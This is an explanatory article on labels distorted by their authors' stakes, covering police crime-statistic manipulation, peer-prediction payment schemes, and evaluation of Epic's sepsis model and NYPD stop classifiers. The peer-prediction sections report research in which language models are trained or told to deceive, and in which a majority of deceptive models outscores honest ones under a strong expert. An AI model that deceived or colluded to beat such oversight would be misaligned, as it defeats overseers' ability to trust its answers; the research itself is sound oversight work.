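An invented example, simpler than their model because it has no offender, shows the steps. A force has 1,000 officers. Those who work hard get a good result half the time, and those who don't never do. Readers see only the reports, and an officer's reputation is worth $1,000 times the chance, given the report, that the officer worked hard. Hard work costs 100 of the officers the equivalent of $100 in effort, another 400 of them $160, and the remaining 500 of them $400. Any officer with a bad result can report a good one, at a cost of $300 in the first column and $350 in the second:

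| | Faking costs $300 | Faking costs $350 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who work hard | 100 | 500 |
| True good results | 50 | 250 |
| Bad results reported as good | 108 | 226 |
| Good results in the statistics | 158 | 476 |
| Chance of hard work, given a good report | 35% | 68% |
| Chance of hard work, given a bad report | 5% | 33% |
| Gain in reputation from a good report | $300 | $350 |

Each fake makes good reports a little less believable, so officers keep faking until the gain in reputation only just covers the cost of faking. Hard work brings a good result half the time, so it is worth half that gain, or $150 in the first column and $175 in the second. The 400 officers for whom hard work costs $160 therefore start working when faking becomes more expensive. Good reports then become much more credible, so more of the officers with bad results find it worth faking a good report.

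The number of false reports more than doubles, even though a good report is now more likely to be true. Reported good results rise by 318 and true ones by 200, so the statistics also exaggerate the improvement. *Juking the Stats* concludes more generally that a policy's effect on reported figures will differ from its effect on the true ones, and may be larger or smaller.

In the invented example, a large enough penalty still stops officers from faking reports. Even if nobody faked, a good report would add only $667 to the value of an officer's reputation, so no officer would pay more than that to fake one. A modest increase in the penalty is dangerous if it improves behaviour without stopping the lies.

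This possibility is theoretical, but misreporting fell sharply in Gujarat. Auditors there gained mainly from pleasing the plants they audited, and the new arrangement removed much of that gain and added rechecks. Police statistics are closer to the model, because a police force's reputation depends partly on figures it compiles itself. A force that raises the penalty for false reports should recheck a sample from before and after the change to find out whether the labels have improved.

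### Washington after its review unit closed

Until about 2013, the police department in Washington, D.C., had a Staff Review Unit that checked crime reports before they became final. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), the unit's staff were civilians and officers on limited duty who worked outside the patrol chain of command. They checked that the crime category matched the officer's narrative and could send a report back for correction. The unit's coordinator had the final say in disputes. The department closed the unit while it was changing its records system and never replaced it.

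Checking categories then fell to district commanders and their supervisors, who were short of time. They also had a stake in the results, because since 2002 the department had used elements of Compstat, a management system that holds commanders accountable for crime figures. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General notes that people who report crime data have an incentive to influence it if their performance is judged by it. In the deterrence condition, closing the unit lowered *q* and left *g* unchanged.

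Other safeguards were missing. Authorised users could change the crime category in an approved report without notifying the officer who wrote it. The software logged these edits, but no unit routinely read the logs. The department didn't track how often supervisors corrected categories, and its risk division had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting. In August 2025 a supervisor who thought three calls were about one event told a dispatcher to record them under a single number. The calls concerned three separate burglaries, and the mistake was discovered because the dispatcher asked about it. The department's written rules still assigned duties to the unit thirteen years after it closed.

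The inspection found no fraud or intent behind these flaws (Newsday, 2026), but the inspectors did not set out to determine whether the published crime figures were accurate. Other inquiries did allege manipulation. In an interim report, the House Oversight Committee accused the then police chief of pressing commanders to produce low figures, while the committee's Democratic staff published a report defending the evidence that crime had fallen. Straight Arrow News' *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* describes internal police findings that a district commander had directed captains to reclassify 390 thefts as misdemeanours.

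Nobody has compared error rates before and after 2013, and the change of records system would complicate the comparison. Washington therefore illustrates how a department can lose the means to notice errors, but it provides no estimate of how many followed.

The police department accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations and expected a new review branch to be fully working by the start of 2027. But it declined the part that called for comparing emergency calls with the resulting crime reports. Without that comparison, reviewers will miss any crime that nobody wrote up or that an officer described as something milder.

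### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Some labels can't be checked by measuring again, as a pollution reading can. No instrument measures whether an officer was respectful, and a panel of reviewers only adds more opinions. *Peer prediction* is a method of paying people for such labels according to how their reports relate to other people's reports on the same case.

Paying raters whenever they agree would lead them to guess each other's answers, as the Phoenix moderators guessed their reviewer's. Peer prediction instead pays a rater for agreement beyond what one would expect without knowing that rater's answer.

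Suppose raters watch recordings of traffic stops and judge whether the officer was respectful. Each rater sees disrespect in 20% of the stops. When one does, a second rater agrees 40% of the time. When the first sees no disrespect, the second sees it 15% of the time. One version of peer prediction pays

$10 × log₂(chance of the peer's answer given the rater's answer ÷ overall chance of the peer's answer).

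| Rater's answer | Peer's answer | Chance given the rater's answer | Overall chance | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrespectful | Disrespectful | 40% | 20% | +$10.00 |
| Disrespectful | Respectful | 60% | 80% | −$4.15 |
| Respectful | Respectful | 85% | 80% | +$0.87 |
| Respectful | Disrespectful | 15% | 20% | −$4.15 |

On average, a rater who sees disrespect earns $1.51 by reporting it (0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $4.15) and loses $1.14 by answering "respectful" instead. A rater who sees no disrespect earns 12 cents by reporting that and loses $2.03 by falsely reporting disrespect. A rater who always answers "respectful" without watching the recordings loses an average of 13 cents per stop. Adding a fixed fee would keep the total positive.

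A rater gains from being honest here if the other rater is honest too and both have the same view of the chances in the table. The company also needs to know those chances, which is difficult for long written answers because almost no two are identical.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model to supply the chances. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and usually much smaller model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The score of the participant whose answer served as the hint is

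log *P*(target's answer | hint) − log *P*(target's answer),

added up over every pairing. An answer scores well if it makes other answers easier to predict. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a confused or dishonest answer is less useful for predicting a good one.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. Under that assumption, no one can gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest, and no other stable arrangement pays anyone more than honesty does.

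The second theorem drops the shared beliefs. It requires everyone's beliefs to come from the same population and differ by a limited amount, and it needs many participants and experts. The number of each has to be at least

(16(*I* + *L*)/*ε*) × log((*I* + *L*)/*ε* + *A*/*δ*),

where *I* limits how informative one answer can be about another, *L* limits how much beliefs differ, *ε* is the most anyone can gain by lying, *A* is the number of possible answers and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. For the traffic-stop ratings, suppose that *I* and *L* are both log 2, meaning that the relevant chances differ by at most a factor of two. Keeping the gain from lying below 0.1, with a 5% chance of failure, would take about 880 raters and 880 experts. In the payment scheme above, 0.1 is worth $1.44, which is more than an honest rater earns per stop. The theorem shows that the problem is solvable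 in principle, but it doesn't cover the small groups in the experiments.

Those experiments are still encouraging. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, and this second round of training never used the correct answers. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than when a 7-billion-parameter judge model chose the preferred answers directly.

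The method was also better at detecting deception when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't answer the question alone, so it relies heavily on the hint, and a misleading hint harms its predictions more.

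A strong expert can therefore be a disadvantage. In a test with participant models of up to 8 billion parameters, scores from an expert with half a billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correct answers, while scores from one with 7 billion had a correlation of −0.16. A judge model with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24, the best result in the comparison. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a few tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some reference labels.

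The method also worked best on subjects where people can check the answers. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging respect in a traffic stop seems closer to the humanities than to mathematics, so these results give little support for using the method on such labels.

### When the peers share a stake

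The main objection to peer prediction is that people with the same stake can give the same false answer. Both theorems are about whether one participant can gain by lying while the others are honest, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't cover collusion.

They tested groups of four models with one, two or three deceptive members. When the expert had 7 billion parameters, a lone deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher in an evenly split group, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a single model would on average have scored higher by being honest if the others hadn't changed.

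This suggests that a weak expert offers some protection against a dishonest majority. But the researchers told the models to deceive on every question. They didn't give several models a shared interest in the same falsehood, which officers in the same force or hospitals under the same payment rule usually have.

In the invented police force, suppose several officers attend each encounter that has no other witnesses, see everything, and receive the payment above for their reports, with the chances estimated from the reports themselves. If they all report every use of force, they agree every time, and each earns $7.22 per encounter on average. If they all leave out the same half, they still agree every time but earn $4.69, because the reports carry less information. Each officer therefore loses $2.53 per encounter, or about $25 for each use of force left out. If staying out of trouble is worth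 more than $25 per omission to them, they do better by all leaving out the same uses of force.

An officer who reports force when their colleagues don't does far worse, even though theirs is the only true label. No officer in the past reports has reported force when a colleague didn't, so the estimated chance of that combination is zero, and the formula gives an unlimited penalty, or whatever maximum the police force has set. The officers don't have to coordinate for this to happen, because each can guess which cases the others will leave out.

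As with estimating error rates, a peer with a different stake would help more than another officer. For example, an officer whose reports were scored against ambulance logs would risk a mismatch by leaving out the use of force. Where footage exists, the police department could also recheck a small random share of encounters and let the result override the peer payment. An officer who was the only one to report force might then be proved right, and the colleagues who left it out might be caught.

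## Measuring accuracy when the test labels share the same authors

However a team handles its training labels, it still has to test the model, usually on held-back cases. If the same officers labelled those cases, the model scores better when it repeats their omissions.

Take the invented police force's 5,000 encounters without witnesses. Officers used force in 1,000 of them and reported it in 500. One model flags exactly the 1,000 encounters with force, while another copies the officers and flags only the 500 they reported. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the model flags:

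| | Model that finds all the force | Model that copies the officers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, tested against the reports | 50% | 100% |
| Recall, tested against the reports | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, tested against the reports | 90% | 100% |
| Precision, tested against the events | 100% | 100% |
| Recall, tested against the events | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy, tested against the events | 100% | 90% |

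A team that chose a model by the usual test would reject the perfect model. It would also reject a model trained with a correction layer, because that model predicts force in 20% of these encounters, while the reports mention it in 10%.

### A sepsis alarm trained on bills

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, which sells medical records software. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

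University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains how Epic defined the label for the first version of its tool. A patient counted as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and the onset was the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a researcher there, pointed out that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Clinicians miss some cases, and Rhee and colleagues found that billing codes for sepsis can rise when the illness doesn't. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis, so hospitals have a stake in both the billing and the timing of treatment.

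In 2021 Singh and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's own hospital. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the government's and counted only scores from before its onset. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same AUC that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used for masked police reports. Here it is the chance that a patient who developed sepsis got a higher score than one who didn't, with a tie counting as half and 0.5 meaning guesswork. (The model that copies the invented officers would score 1 against their reports and 0.75 against the events.)

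Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert on 18% of patients and still missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight people to find one case.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. This is the problem with a test that uses the training label's definition, since its score can be correct and still measure something that staff on the ward don't need to know.

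### Scores from before anyone suspected sepsis

A score from before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis may still come too late to help, because clinicians often start treatment first. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked at 77,582 stays at the same hospital and took the model's highest score in each. They then varied how late in the stay a score could count:

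| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision of alerts | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so an alert issued before the first order was about as likely to be right as an alert on a randomly chosen patient.

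The model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun to treat the infection. But an earlier cut-off also gives the model less information and a patient's score less time to peak. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by building a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Between the same two cut-offs, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. So more than half of the fall for Epic's model may come from predicting earlier with less data. The rest is consistent with Epic's model relying on clinicians' suspicions.

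### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 results. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning that hospitals need to do first, and had picked a low threshold that produces more false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports that Epic also said the model could detect sepsis up to four hours before clinicians did, and that customers could see its full formula.

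The 183 patients matter, but for each of them the hospital would have had about 38 stays with an alert. The complaint about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, though the researchers used a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The complaint doesn't apply to the AUROC, which doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its threshold.

A later study looked at higher thresholds, where the model was more accurate. EHRIntelligence reports that clinicians had typically acted 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached those thresholds. This time Epic replied that most of its customers used lower thresholds, which give earlier alerts (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*). Both of Epic's replies can be right, because lowering the threshold brings earlier alerts and more false ones.

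Epic's best evidence for the original model doesn't rely on sepsis labels. In a trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the warnings. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that the director credited the hospital's team and procedures as well as the software. The trial doesn't contradict the AUROC of 0.47, which measured what the score added, because the trial measured the combined effect of the warnings, staff and procedures. An alert that merely repeats a doctor's suspicion could still help if it makes a pharmacist act faster.

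In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, trained on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when they used scores from before clinicians showed any sign of recognising sepsis. The original model did worse at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the first.

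The improvement looks real, but clinicians' decisions still help determine the label. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, and Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, and a correct alert on that patient counts as a false alarm. The invented model that detected every use of force lost half its measured precision in the same way.

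The model may also have influenced its own test labels. The hospitals were already using its alerts, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that cause a patient to be labeled as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that sepsis rates hadn't changed at any site, and all four had already used alerts from the old model, which makes a large effect less likely.

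Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ruled out this influence by running the second version without showing anyone its scores. They compared the same predictions, for 198,494 hospital visits, with three definitions:

| Definition taken as correct | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Judging hospitals' quality of care | 2,366 | 0.94 |
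| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Under Sepsis-3, counting only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference. Counting only scores from before the first lactate test reduced the AUROC to 0.75 but raised a measure of precision from 0.24 to 0.38, so it may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing.

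The definitions also identify different patients. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* found sepsis in 4.4% to 11.3% of the same hospital visits, depending on the definition. Sepsis-3 identified 21,550 cases and the Adult Sepsis Event definition identified 12,494, but only 7,763 cases met both definitions.

### Finding unreported stops from what officers say

New York's street stops allow a comparison of test sets that treat different people's judgements as correct. In *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*, Denerstein (2026) sent the court a study by Rob Voigt, Nicholas Camp and two colleagues, who trained classifiers on transcripts of body-camera recordings. They took some of their labels from the retired judges' audit and others from the monitor's yearly reviews. In those reviews, two experts check recordings that officers marked as Level 2, a category of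 questioning in which the person is still free to leave.

The most accurate classifier overall was a simple one that gives a weight to each word and short phrase. In every test, the researchers used equal numbers of the two kinds of encounter, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Task | Encounters used | Whose judgement counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell stops from low-level encounters | Only those that officers had documented properly | The officers', where the judges agreed | 91.0% |
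| Tell unreported stops from true low-level encounters | Only those that officers had marked as Level 2 | The monitor's experts' | 72.9% |
| Tell stops from low-level encounters | Both samples together | The judges' and the experts' | 81.7% |
| Tell unlawful stops from lawful ones | Stops in the judges' sample | The judges' | 71.6% |

The 91.0% result shows that stops and casual encounters usually sound different, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier finds stops that officers failed to report, because the researchers had removed those cases from the test. Officers who document a stop properly are more likely to mention "the reason" for it or to tell people whether they are "free to go". In unreported stops, officers more often use vaguer phrases, such as "you don't mind", and civilians object more. A classifier that relies on phrases like "the reason" and "free to go" will therefore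 do worst on stops where officers were least open about what they were doing.

The 72.9% figure is the one that matters for an audit. Some of the 18-point gap probably has other causes. After balancing, the researchers had only about 430 encounters for this task. All the transcripts came from software that got about 31% of words wrong, whereas people had corrected some of the transcripts in the other sample.

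Balanced tests also make a classifier look more useful than it would be on patrol recordings. The experts judged 18.7% of the Level 2 recordings to be unreported stops. If the classifier were right 72.9% of the time on both kinds of encounter, about 38% of the recordings it flagged would be unreported stops. The judges had found stops in only 3% of a broader sample of low-level encounters, and at that rate only about 8% of the flagged recordings would be unreported stops.

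Ranking the recordings is more practical than flagging them. Voigt and colleagues ranked the monitor's 1,156 recordings using the classifier trained on both samples, and scored each recording with a version that hadn't been trained on it. The top 300, about a quarter, contained just over half of the 216 unreported stops the experts found. Reviewers would have found an unreported stop in 36.3% of those 300 recordings, about twice the rate in a random sample.

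The other half were further down the list, perhaps because the evidence was visual, such as several officers standing around someone. Voigt and colleagues therefore suggest using the ranking to find individual cases and a random sample to measure how common they are.

They also estimate that the top 3% of low-level recordings, or 5,490 a month, would nearly all be unreported stops. This seems too high, because it rests on seven recordings at the top of the ranking, which are 3% of the 216 unreported stops but only 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings. The same 0.6% of the department's 183,000 low-level recordings a month would be about 1,100. Those 183,000 also include Level 1 encounters, which are milder than the ones in the monitor's sample.

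### Running a fair test

A fair test starts with a random sample of cases that have reference labels and were not used in training. This sample should also be separate from any sample used to estimate reporting rates. Otherwise, a chance result that makes the correction look right will also make the test score look good. The test sample needs enough positive cases, because recall depends only on those. Among 400 random encounters without witnesses, about 80 would involve force, so a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

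The team should then report results separately for each group of authors and each size of stake. In the invented example, the model that copies the officers finds 72.5% of uses of force overall, but 95% of those with witnesses and only 50% of those without.

New York's police units differ in a similar way. In the monitor's 2023 sample, patrol officers documented 65.8% of their stops, while two kinds of specialised unit documented about 47%. A classifier that copied officers' labels would miss about a third of the patrol stops and more than half of the specialised units' stops. A higher share of the specialised units' stops were also unlawful (25% and 36%, compared with 8% for patrol), so those units may have had more reason to leave stops undocumented. Careless work could also explain both the lower documentation rate and the higher share of unlawful stops.

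Testing at the moment of use means deciding when somebody would act on the prediction, then removing every input and score from after that time. An official definition may not give the right time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) found that the onset time under Sepsis-3 differed from the times at which 153 clinicians would have started treatment.

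The test should also count alerts as staff receive them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 stays. The usual method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay if the patient never developed it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, but ward staff can't know in advance which eight hours to look at. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

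Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after the first. Muting them for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later correct ones. Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local retraining, while Dutta and colleagues used retraining and found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the next eight hours.

Reviewing disagreements by hand shows whether the model or the author was wrong. But reviewers also need to check some cases where the two agree. Suppose a more realistic model flags 700 of the 5,000 encounters without witnesses, including 450 of the 500 that officers reported. Reviewers watch the footage of all 300 disagreements. They find force in 200 of the 250 encounters that only the model flagged, and in all 50 that only the officers reported:

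| | Tested against the reports | After reviewing disagreements | Tested against the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with force | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 450 | 650 | 650 |
| Precision | 64% | 93% | 93% |
| Recall | 90% | 93% | 65% |

The review corrects the precision estimate but leaves the recall estimate far too high, because the model and the officers missed the same 300 uses of force. Those are among the 4,250 encounters where neither indicated force. A random sample of 300 encounters from that group would include about 21 with force, enough to show that the recall estimate is too high.

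A team with no reference labels can still calculate a range for its model's accuracy. For the model that finds all 1,000 uses of force, suppose the officers' 500 reports of force are true but nobody has footage of the other encounters. The model's precision could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Its recall could be as low as 11%, if officers used force in all 4,000 encounters it didn't flag and in none of the 500 it flagged that officers hadn't reported. Outside evidence that officers report at least 40% of the force they use would raise that lower limit to 40%. If reviewers checked 100 random encounters from the 4,000 and found no force, the lower limit would rise to about 81%.
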